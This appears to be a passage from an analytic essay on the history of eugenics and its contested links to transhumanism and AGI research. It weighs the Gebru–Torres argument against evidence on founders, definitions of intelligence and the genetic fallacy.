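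Later eugenicists changed the means much more than the aim. Governments used coercion, some organisations offered honours or money, and more recent writers have wanted to leave the decision to parents. These differences make eugenics hard to define. A definition that requires coercion would exclude Galton's own lecture, while one that requires only the wish for healthier heredity would include almost every prenatal test.

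### Negative and positive eugenics

Negative eugenics means preventing people considered unfit from having children, for example by confining them to institutions, forbidding them to marry or sterilising them. In the United States, Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between then and 1963, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Most of the victims had mental disabilities, but officials also targeted orphans and people who were deaf, blind, epileptic or homeless. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, which IEET's *Transhumanism and Eugenics* cites as a sign of how respectable the idea was. Canada, Australia, Switzerland and several Nordic countries had state programmes too. In Germany, the Nazis forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's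 *A Short History of Eugenics*, and went on to murder millions they regarded as inferior.

Even if officials had picked the right people, sterilisation would have done very little to reduce many inherited conditions. A recessive condition develops only in children who inherit the harmful variant of a gene from both parents. Suppose one affects 1 person in 10,000. The variant then makes up 1% of all copies of the gene, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and about 1 person in 50 carries a single copy without being ill. If a government sterilised every affected person before they had children, healthy carriers would still pass the variant on, and the condition would affect 1 person in 10,201 in the next generation. Halving the number of cases would take about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

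This arithmetic is an objection to the method of eugenics but not to its aim, and some geneticists concluded that it needed better methods. In *Out of the Night* (1935), the American Hermann Muller called the existing movement "hopelessly perverted" by race and class prejudice and proposed a eugenic programme of his own.

Muller's programme was a form of positive eugenics, which means encouraging people considered superior to have more children. He and others wanted women to conceive with the sperm of men they considered outstanding. In practice, eugenicists did much less of this than they proposed. At American state fairs in the 1920s, judges at "Fitter Family" contests examined households and awarded medals to the winners. The terms "positive" and "negative" describe only whether someone wants more births of one kind or fewer of another, not whether the methods are voluntary or coercive.

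### Julian Huxley's two causes

The best-documented link between eugenics and transhumanism is Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He became a fellow of the British Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and was its vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. These dates come from *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025), the most detailed study of the connection.

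In the 1920s Huxley supported the segregation and sterilisation of people whom doctors called feeble-minded, and wanted society or the state to control who could have children. His views on class and race then changed, and by 1936 he thought that poor diets explained why the lower classes were shorter, and that most so-called racial traits were cultural. He said that a great eugenic movement could begin only once everyone had equal living conditions and opportunities. But he argued for the rest of his life that society should discourage people with "inferior" genes from having children.

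In a private note in February 1951, Julian Huxley proposed "transhumanism" as a name for "the religion of the future". He took the word from "transhumanised", which a character uses in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He had been calling his outlook "evolutionary humanism", and Dunér concludes from Huxley's papers that he considered the two names more or less interchangeable. Others had already used similar words, including the French engineer Jean Coutrot in 1937, but Coutrot was not thinking about evolution.

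In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which made the word known, Huxley argued that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species, with "man remaining man". Huxley also supported eugenics, but the word does not appear in the essay, and someone who had read nothing else by him could miss the connection. He asks for better education, less depressing towns and techniques of spiritual development. He comes closest to eugenics when he calls for "quality of people, not mere quantity", from which he concludes that the world needs a policy to slow population growth.

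His other writings make that reading hard to defend. Since the 1930s he had described control over human reproduction as an essential step towards controlling human destiny, and he became president of the Eugenics Society two years after the essay appeared. It is well documented that the man who popularised "transhumanism" was a committed eugenicist, and that he regarded both eugenics and transhumanism as part of directing human evolution. It is harder to establish what later transhumanists took from him.

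### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

Max More published the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense in 1990, more than three decades after Huxley's essay. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, quotes More's statement that he coined this sense independently. Natasha Vita-More, another leading transhumanist, has called the connection with Huxley a misconception.

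Dunér has found several people who could have passed the idea from Huxley to More. D. S. Halacy credited Huxley with the concept of the transhuman in *Cyborg* (1965), a popular book about merging people with machines. Robert Ettinger, who launched the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972, but later could not remember where he had come across the word. The psychologist Timothy Leary, whom the Extropians admired, co-edited a 1965 collection that included an essay by Huxley. More may well have absorbed some of Huxley's ideas through people like these without reading him, but this is an inference from who read whom. Dunér thinks the wider cultural and technological trends would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the term.

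The remaining links are much firmer. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Many people first encountered transhumanism in the mid-1990s through the institute's mailing list. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. They wanted an academically respectable organisation that was open to people with any political views. Anders Sandberg, a regular on the institute's mailing list, and Max More both contributed to its founding documents. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

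These organisations differed from the old eugenics societies mainly over who should decide. *Extropy* advertised a recorded lecture in which More asked how humankind could change its nature "without the oppression of central control and social engineering". He also developed the idea of morphological freedom, a person's right to alter their own body or leave it alone. Huxley had cared about the species, and would hardly have seen individual choice as the main point.

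Transhumanists expected the comparison with eugenics. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* includes a question about the Extropian position on racism and eugenics, and a later document with the same title, now in version 3.0, includes one about whether transhumanists advocate eugenics. According to Dunér, the later document attributes transhumanists' deep suspicion of "collectively orchestrated change" to the lessons of the Second World War.

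Critics find this break less complete than transhumanists do. The scholar Susan Levin, whom Thomas quotes, considers Anglo-American eugenics the closest antecedent of transhumanism. Dunér gives an example of similar arguments from the two movements. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer argued that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from selected sperm, because the child would embody their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. The resemblance doesn't show that Bostrom borrowed from Brewer, since two people who defend choosing children's traits will probably think of some of the same arguments.

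### Eugenics in Bostrom's history

Bostrom traces transhumanism to different origins in his 2005 history. He begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, whose hero looks for a way to escape death, and finds the roots of the modern movement in Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment. Among twentieth-century works, he emphasizes J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923), which predicted that people would use genetics to become taller, healthier and smarter.

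He writes that both left-wing progressives and racists supported eugenics, gives the figures for American sterilisation, and reports that people now almost universally condemn the programmes. In his account, the Holocaust and Stalinism discredited attempts by central authorities to impose a better world, and optimists turned to science and technology instead.

Soon afterwards Bostrom introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but does not mention that he was president of the Eugenics Society. We can infer little from this about Bostrom's own opinion of eugenics, but the omission makes his history weak evidence that eugenics and transhumanism were clearly separate. Readers could easily conclude that eugenics merely existed alongside transhumanism, when Huxley, who named transhumanism, had spent decades in the eugenics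 movement. Haldane's case is more complicated: Dunér includes him among the scientists who at some point advocated a form of eugenics, while Thomas stresses that Haldane rejected Galton's cruder claims.

Torres (2023) treats the later ideologies as old ideas under new names in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series of articles that opens with an email Bostrom sent in 1996. That is too simple for the Extropians, who left decisions about enhancement to individuals instead of the state. The change matters a great deal to anyone a state might otherwise have sterilised. But the Extropians kept the aim of better human beings, and philosophers have argued at length about whether private choice is enough to make that aim acceptable.

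### Liberal eugenics and its critics

In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defended a version of eugenics under that name. Parents already use food, schooling and music lessons to try to improve their children's abilities. Agar argued that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's environment, they may also produce it by changing the child's genes, provided the result is comparable. In his version, the state should not promote any single idea of a good human being, and parents should not use their freedom to narrow the lives their child could choose. Agar has since argued against the radical enhancement that many transhumanists want, so a person can defend liberal eugenics without being a transhumanist.

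The comparison with schooling has two weaknesses. Children cannot undo their parents' genetic choices the way they can quit the violin. Choosing between embryos also does not improve any child's life, because a different choice would have produced a different child.

In 2001, Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, which is that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, based on the available information. Bostrom gives the example of a couple with two embryos that are identical except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma. Under the principle, they should choose the other embryo. Savulescu thinks it is acceptable to try to persuade parents to follow the principle, but not to force them. He applied it to intelligence as well as disease, and would allow such selection even if it increased inequality.

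Agar therefore holds that parents may choose, while Savulescu holds that they have a moral reason to choose the best expected life and can be wrong to ignore it. Savulescu's position requires comparing lives. He must be able to say in some cases that one life would probably go better than another, but he does not need to rank everyone on a single scale.

Robert Sparrow attacked this position in "A Not-So-New Eugenics" (2011). He argued that how well a life goes depends partly on how other people treat the person living it. In a racist society, a child with lighter skin may have better prospects, and in a homophobic society, a child who will be heterosexual may too. Parents who followed procreative beneficence would then have a reason to select children with the favoured traits. If enough parents did so, their separate decisions could produce much the same population that an old-fashioned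 eugenicist would have wanted. Sparrow added that people who judge policies by their consequences have no firm objection to state pressure if it produces better lives.

Savulescu can reply that his principle gives one reason among several, and that the harm of reinforcing prejudice may outweigh it. That would protect the principle from Sparrow's worst examples, but it would not stop parents from making such choices if they care more about their own child than about the effect on society.

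South Korea provides some evidence of what happens when parents make these choices privately. Once ultrasound made it easy to learn the sex of a fetus, many families aborted girls, and by 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The government had banned the practice, so the pattern came from families, not the state. It disappeared within about two decades as the preference for sons faded. Private choices can therefore reproduce an old prejudice on a national scale, but they can also change when the prejudice does, whereas a change in attitudes could not undo a sterilisation.

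### Carrier screening, embryo selection and brain implants

Three present-day practices show how much depends on the definition. The American sterilisation laws are included for comparison.

| Practice | Aim | Means | Unit | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sterilisation laws | Better heredity | Coercion | Population | "Fit" and "unfit" people |
| Carrier screening | Avoiding a particular inherited disease | Private choice, sometimes with community pressure | Couple | Health above disease |
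| Embryo selection for intelligence | A child with better hereditary traits | Purchase by parents | Family | Embryos by predicted intelligence |
| Brain implant in a consenting adult | Restoring or adding an ability | Private choice | Individual | None among people |

Carrier screening tells healthy people whether they have one copy of a recessive disease variant. If both partners carry a variant for the same disease, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of developing it. Dor Yeshorim, an organisation that has served Orthodox Jewish communities since the 1980s, tests young people before they marry for conditions such as Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before the age of five. It tells couples whether the match is safe, but does not tell individuals whether they are carriers, so that nobody is stigmatised as one.

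This is close to the influence over marriage that Galton wanted, but its purpose is much narrower. Carriers who marry non-carriers still pass the variant on, so the programme spares families a dying child without removing the variant from the population. It seems misleading to call this eugenics without further explanation. The case is harder when the condition is compatible with a good life, as deafness is, because many disabled people see screening for it as a judgement on lives like theirs.

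Embryo selection for predicted intelligence fits the definition much better. After in vitro fertilisation, a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo. A company then reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce a score. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling services that included predictions of intelligence, for about $6,000 to $50,000. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points compared with choosing at random. Some companies claim larger gains, and more accurate scores would increase the gain. The scores are most accurate for people of European descent, because they made up most of the research participants.

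Nobody forces these customers to take part, and so few children are conceived this way that the effect on the population is negligible for now. Those are large differences from 1927. But the parents are paying for better heredity and ranking their possible children by a trait that Galton prized, so "liberal eugenics", the name under which Agar defended the practice, is a fair description.

A brain implant in a consenting adult is not eugenic in any useful sense. In January 2024 Musk's company Neuralink gave one to a paralysed man, who learned to move a computer cursor with his thoughts. His children will not inherit it, and giving it to him did not require ranking anyone below anyone else. Galton's 1904 definition of eugenics also included influences that develop inborn qualities "to the utmost advantage", which might just cover an implant, but that wording would cover good schooling too,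 and Galton did not discuss that half of the definition in his lecture.

Bostrom lists embryo testing and closer links between people and computers among the technologies that could transform the human condition. Transhumanists group the two together as ways to overcome human limits. The history of eugenics is a reason to worry about companies that rank embryos by intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether a paralysed man should have an implant.

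## What a eugenic origin would show about AGI today

The man who made the word "transhumanism" known was a leading eugenicist, but it takes several more steps to reach a conclusion about companies that train AI models today. DAIR summarises Gebru and Torres's version of those steps on its website. The values behind the goal of AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and "as a result" racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which leads to systems that harm marginalised groups. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

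1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. Transhumanists gave AI research the goal of AGI.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among people who are building AGI.
4. Those attitudes shape the systems they build.
5. The project of building AGI is therefore suspect.

The historical premises matter less than they seem to. If AGI developers hold discriminatory attitudes today and build them into their products, the project is suspect whoever invented transhumanism. Otherwise, the history shows only that some people with bad views once had an idea that others later used. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres separately charges that longtermism descends from eugenics and that longtermists have significant connections with people who have expressed racist, ableist or classist views.

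### Where the goal came from

The claim that eugenicists developed transhumanism is partly right. Huxley, a eugenicist, popularised the word, but Max More says he arrived at the modern idea independently. The claim that transhumanists then gave AI its goal looks strongest for Ben Goertzel. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with Torres, Gebru says she had expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AGI and was sad to find a direct one. She had read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited, and then his cosmist manifesto, and concluded that he wants AGI because he wants to create posthumans.

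The history of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" fits a eugenic origin less neatly. The first person known to have used it was Mark Gubrud, a physicist, in a 1997 article warning about the dangers of new military technology. He went on to criticise transhumanism and campaign against autonomous weapons. Goertzel got the phrase from Shane Legg in 2002, while looking for a book title. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes his admission that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only later.

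The goal of AGI is much older than the phrase. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the same 1955 proposal for the ambition to match human intelligence. Huxley published his essay on transhumanism in 1957. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon studied how people solve problems and run organisations, and his prediction does not depend on the idea of a posthuman.

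Even the hope for machines that surpass us has a source in computing. The "intelligence explosion" that singularitarians expect comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He described it in 1965 and concluded that the first machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Here the influence ran from AI research to transhumanism, the opposite of the direction that a eugenic origin for AGI would require.

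Gebru adds that other writers have found eugenic undertones in AI from McCarthy onward. There are also biographical links. Minsky later advised Alcor, an organisation that freezes the dead. Shannon spent the summer of 1939 at the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island, the centre of American eugenics, while writing a doctoral thesis on the algebra of genetics. This connects AI's founders to eugenics more directly than any link through Huxley, but it had no visible influence on the Dartmouth proposal, whose topics included language, artificial neurons and self-improving machines.

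Gebru and Torres have a better case if they mean that transhumanists revived the goal of building human-level machines. By the 1990s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and many found the subject of human-level machines slightly embarrassing. Transhumanists were prominent in the small group that kept talking about it.

### What the founders of the AGI companies wanted

One ideology cannot easily account for the three people who started DeepMind in 2010, because their backgrounds were quite different. Legg fits the argument closely. He had worked for Goertzel, and has said that he came to expect AGI by about 2028 after reading Kurzweil in 2001. Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and he wanted to understand intelligence and then use it to speed up science. Mustafa Suleyman had helped set up a telephone helpline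 for young Muslims, and was looking for ways to tackle social problems on a larger scale.

The evidence of the OpenAI founders' motives is unusually good because Musk's lawsuit against the company made their emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later Ilya Sutskever, another founder, reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They were afraid of a rival, but to fear losing a race to AGI they first had to believe that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. In 2015 that belief was much more common around LessWrong than in most computer science departments.

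Gebru herself also points to rivalry. In the conversation with Torres, she says that since DeepMind's early days, whenever Musk has been unable to control a company that claims to be creating AGI, he has panicked about an apocalypse and started something of his own. A desire for control explains that pattern at least as well as transhumanism does.

Anthropic has the closest ties to the TESCREAL movements. Jaan Tallinn led its first round of investment in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. Its founders also had aims other than safety. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, has written that powerful AI might fit a century of medical progress into a decade and double the human lifespan. This is a transhumanist hope, though he may not have got it from transhumanists.

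Profit explains the race to build AGI better in recent years than in 2010, when AGI was a poor way to get rich because most investors thought it was a fantasy. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. A later agreement between the two companies reportedly set the threshold for AGI at about $100 billion in profits. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, sixteen times as much as Bankman-Fried's companies had invested. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a similar change in the use of the term "AGI", which OpenAI took up in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would surpass us and which later became central to marketing.

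The Chinese company DeepSeek is a rough comparison. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money with a hedge fund, founded it in 2023 with AGI as its stated goal, and he has no known connection with the seven ideologies. But he started after OpenAI had shown what large language models could do, so we can't tell from his example whether anyone would have begun the race without transhumanists.

Gebru concedes that Hinton and Bengio, whose work on deep learning made the current systems possible, were not part of the TESCREAL bundle. In her account, the AGI companies came out of a merger between deep learning researchers and people who were. This history is plausible but supports a smaller claim than the one in the argument. The race to build AGI probably started some years earlier because transhumanists kept an unfashionable goal alive and found its first investors. They did not invent the goal or the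 main technique, and most of the money has come from elsewhere.

### The 1996 email and the survival of eugenic attitudes

In 1996, Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, joined a discussion of offensive communication on the Extropians' mailing list. He wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He denied disliking black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly, then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear him. Torres came across the email in 2022 and quotes it in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

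Bostrom published the email himself after hearing that someone had been searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he completely repudiated the message, called the slur repulsive, and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for inequality in social outcomes, sometimes including cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and left the question to others. He does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours giving parents a wide choice of genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. Oxford University, where he then worked, investigated and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and found his apology sincere.

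Torres objects that the apology reads like public relations and never withdraws the claim about intelligence. The objection has some force, because Bostrom declined to give an opinion about genetics after expressing one in 1996, and readers reasonably wanted to know whether he had changed his mind. He left to others the question of whether genes contribute to the IQ gap between black and white Americans, but it is less open than he made it sound. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genes to be responsible. Environments can therefore produce gaps as large as this one, and nobody has shown that genes contribute to it.

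Effective altruists argued furiously over Bostrom's email, and many were as angry as Torres. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, and one member of the movement's online forum called for him to resign as director of the Future of Humanity Institute. A contributor to the forum thread *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* wrote that he seemed as if he might still hold the views to some degree. Another, in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, accused him of proudly declaring a false and racist belief in white superiority. Others defended him, some arguing that such criticism stifled honest discussion.

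Torres bases the charge on Bostrom's published work as well as one old email. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four categories and defined three by what happens to "posthumanity". A "crunch", for example, is a future in which people live on but can never become posthuman. One possible crunch was "dysgenic" pressure, a term from the eugenics literature for a decline in a population's hereditary quality. Bostrom noted that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children, and that over a long period humanity might evolve to be more fertile and less intelligent.

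Torres quotes only part of this passage. In the rest, Bostrom largely dismissed the danger. He pointed out that IQ scores had been rising, that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, and that evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. The passage is therefore poor evidence that he feared the fertility of the poor as Galton did, though it is better evidence that he shared Galton's interest in the heredity of intelligence. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg mentioned the correlation again in 2017. In 2014, he and Carl Shulman had estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11 IQ points, over four times the figure that Karavani's team later reached.

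The psychologist and eugenicist Raymond Cattell had already tested a forecast of this kind. In the 1930s he measured the intelligence of ten-year-olds in Leicester, found that the lower scorers came from larger families, and predicted a decline in national intelligence. When he tested the city's ten-year-olds again in 1949, the average score had risen slightly.

David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at an Oxford institute for longtermist research, has compiled the most systematic record of contacts with race science. His blog, *Reflective Altruism*, has a series on "human biodiversity", a euphemism for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. One case is Manifest, a prediction-market conference in Berkeley that draws many Rationalists. Its speakers have included Richard Hanania, who once wrote for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym and has since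 renounced those writings, and Jonathan Anomaly, who published an article called "Defending Eugenics" and later joined the embryo-screening company Herasight. The organisers said they had invited people for their interest in prediction markets and related subjects. Thorstad also examines Scott Alexander, a blogger who is one of the most widely read Rationalists. In a leaked email that Torres quotes, Alexander called human biodiversity "probably partially correct" and asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said so.

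These cases differ in weight. Alexander's email records what he privately believed, while an invitation to Hanania shows what the organisers were willing to overlook. Torres also criticises the philosopher William MacAskill for accepting an endorsement for his book from the podcaster Sam Harris, who had defended the race science of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. That tells us very little about MacAskill's views. By contrast, the World Transhumanist Association's published FAQ rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" of the old eugenics. Torres is right that such a public declaration cannot outweigh what people do, but it is evidence against the idea that transhumanism requires racism.

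The cases show that beliefs about race and intelligence which most scholars reject are more welcome in parts of these communities than at an ordinary university. They do not show that such beliefs are pervasive, or that people hold them because transhumanism descends from eugenics. In 1996, the year of Bostrom's email, about one in ten white Americans told the General Social Survey that black people were worse off because they had less inborn ability to learn, down from about a quarter in 1977. Very few of them can have been transhumanists. To support the words "as a result", Gebru and Torres would need to show that such views are more common among AGI developers than among people of similar age, income and education. It would also matter whether the people who hold these views decide how companies such as Google train their models, since bloggers do not.

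### Intelligence as a single rank

Eugenic ideas could also reach AGI through the concept of intelligence, even if no developer held a racist belief. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL communities' obsession with IQ back to first-wave eugenicists. The philosopher Stephen Cave gave a fuller history in "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020), arguing that Europeans used a supposed ranking by intelligence to justify colonial rule, slavery and the exclusion of women, and that AI researchers adopted the word without considering its history. Cave has also suggested that men who think their intelligence entitles them to rule would naturally fear a more intelligent machine.

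Galton made such a ranking in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He sorted men into lettered grades of ability and placed black people, on average, two grades below white people. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon designed the first practical intelligence test to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet denied that it measured a fixed quantity. Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for Americans in 1916, was a eugenicist who hoped it would help reduce births among people he considered feeble-minded.

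In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that intelligence is one thing. He had noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a hidden general factor, *g*. Suppose that three tests reflect *g* with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests, a measure of how closely their scores go together, is then the product of their strengths, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A psychologist can work backwards from these correlations to the strengths. In 1912 Spearman and a colleague imagined that society might one day require a minimum level of *g* for voting and for having children.

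However, Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general factor. Suppose the mind consists of many small, unrelated abilities, and the three tests draw at random on 64%, 49% and 36% of them. Any two tests will share some abilities by chance. The correlation between them is the square root of the product of their proportions, so the first pair has √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, and the others come to 0.48 and 0.42 as before. We cannot determine from the test scores which theory is right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same criticism of researchers who have looked for *g* in the test results of AI systems.

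AGI definitions vary in how much they owe to this tradition. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this treats other work as less valuable, which is a fair complaint, but its origins are in economics and not in IQ. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter came much closer to a universal rank in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

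Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. The formula gives every possible agent, from a thermostat to a superintelligence, a place on one line, though nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. Its mathematics came from the theory of computation. But Legg and Hutter had first collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, many of them from psychologists.

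The most direct link to eugenics is in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early form of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, with 51 other signatories, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The statement also reported lower average IQ scores for black Americans and said genetics could be involved. Gottfredson had received grants from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president, Harry Laughlin, wrote the model law behind the sterilisation statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*.

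It is much harder to say how the definition's link to eugenics affected the paper. The borrowed definition describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The Microsoft researchers then tested GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, drawing, law and understanding other people. They could have run the same tests with a dictionary definition. The citation was careless and presented a contested political document as neutral science, but it does not seem to have changed any result.

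In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors published "A Definition of AGI", which uses psychometrics much more thoroughly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities named partly after the same Raymond Cattell who predicted Britain's decline. The paper divides intelligence into ten equally weighted areas, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, including zero for storing new long-term memories.

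A profile of ten abilities is a less eugenic picture of intelligence than a single *g*, since it shows that a system can be very strong in some areas and very weak in others. But adding the ten scores together produces a single ranking again. A system with perfect marks in nine areas and no ability to form memories would score 90%, yet it could not hold most jobs. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice that no experiment could confirm. Using a "well-educated adult" as the standard is also a choice, and it means that many people would score below 100% on a scale of supposedly human abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly argue that the emphasis on generality in AGI overlooks how much people's abilities vary.

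None of these definitions enters the training of a language model directly. Developers train a model to predict text and then adjust it with people's ratings and with tasks that a computer can check. The concept of intelligence has more influence, though still a modest one, on what companies measure and advertise. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it published the model's scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test that the eugenicist Carl Brigham developed in the 1920s from army intelligence tests. By 1930 Brigham had publicly withdrawn his claims about race. A company that pursues exam results may neglect what exams leave out, such as patience with a confused user.

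Harmful systems also do not come mainly from people who want AGI. *Gender Shades* tested narrow commercial face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The software that wrongly flagged black defendants was even further from AGI. Unrepresentative data and indifference to who suffers from the errors are enough to produce such results. That indifference may well be related to racism, but if so, the problem spans the whole industry, and AGI developers did not inherit it from Huxley.

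Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also think the quest for "a superior being akin to a machine-god" has led companies to build systems with no defined task, which nobody can test properly. Companies also have a simpler motive, since they can sell one general model to customers with thousands of different needs. The criticism about testing is serious, but it would be equally serious if AGI had no link to eugenics.

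### When an origin counts as evidence

In a 1934 logic textbook, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave the name "genetic fallacy" to the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but other chemists confirmed the ring structure with tests that didn't depend on his dream.

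*Against TESCREALISM* makes a related objection to the acronym, that anyone can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things. Historical descent is a stronger connection than grouping, since letters and society records can confirm it. But it has a similar weakness, because most ideas have a disreputable ancestor if a historian goes back far enough.

Origins are still good evidence sometimes. If we believe something only because a person told us, that person's motives matter. If someone thinks AGI will benefit everybody because Altman has promised it, they should care what Altman stands to gain. Origins also matter when people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. A young engineer who moves to Berkeley, where most of his friends expect superintelligence, will probably start to expect it too, so his change of mind is weak evidence that superintelligence is coming. Neither point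 shows that the belief is false. If the engineer also has an argument about computing power, his critics must answer it.

The history of an idea can also suggest where to look for mistakes. A researcher who knows how Terman used intelligence tests has a reason to ask who designed a new benchmark and whose abilities it leaves out. This is the best use of Gebru and Torres's history, and it fits the word "suspect" in the sense of deserving a closer look. The stronger conclusion, that the idea is probably wrong, needs evidence about present attitudes and systems, and that evidence is patchy.

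### The same argument about statistics

Statistics is a useful test because its links to eugenics are stronger than AGI's. In 1886 Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. Children of unusually tall or short parents were, on average, only about two-thirds as far from the norm as their parents were. He called this "regression towards mediocrity", and it was the beginning of regression, the standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. Galton went on to develop correlation. Karl Pearson, the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, gave correlation its modern formula, and in 1925 he used statistics to argue that Jewish immigrant children were inferior to native British ones. Ronald Fisher, who later held the same chair, founded much of modern experimental statistics and defended eugenics all his life.

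These men developed their methods largely to study heredity, so the first steps of the argument rest on a direct link. Yet people don't reject a regression because Galton invented the method. ProPublica's reporters used a later form of it to show that the sentencing software gave black defendants higher risk scores even after allowing for criminal history, age and sex. Using a mathematical tool does not require sharing its inventor's purpose, and anyone can check whether the tool works.

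Critics of statistics have still learned something from its eugenic history. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page recommends "How eugenics shaped statistics", an article by the mathematician Aubrey Clayton. Clayton argues that Galton, Pearson and Fisher used the apparent objectivity of numbers to give their prejudices authority, and that researchers still treat significance tests with too much reverence. But the case against these tests depends on how often they mislead scientists, and statisticians with no interest in Fisher's politics have also made that case.

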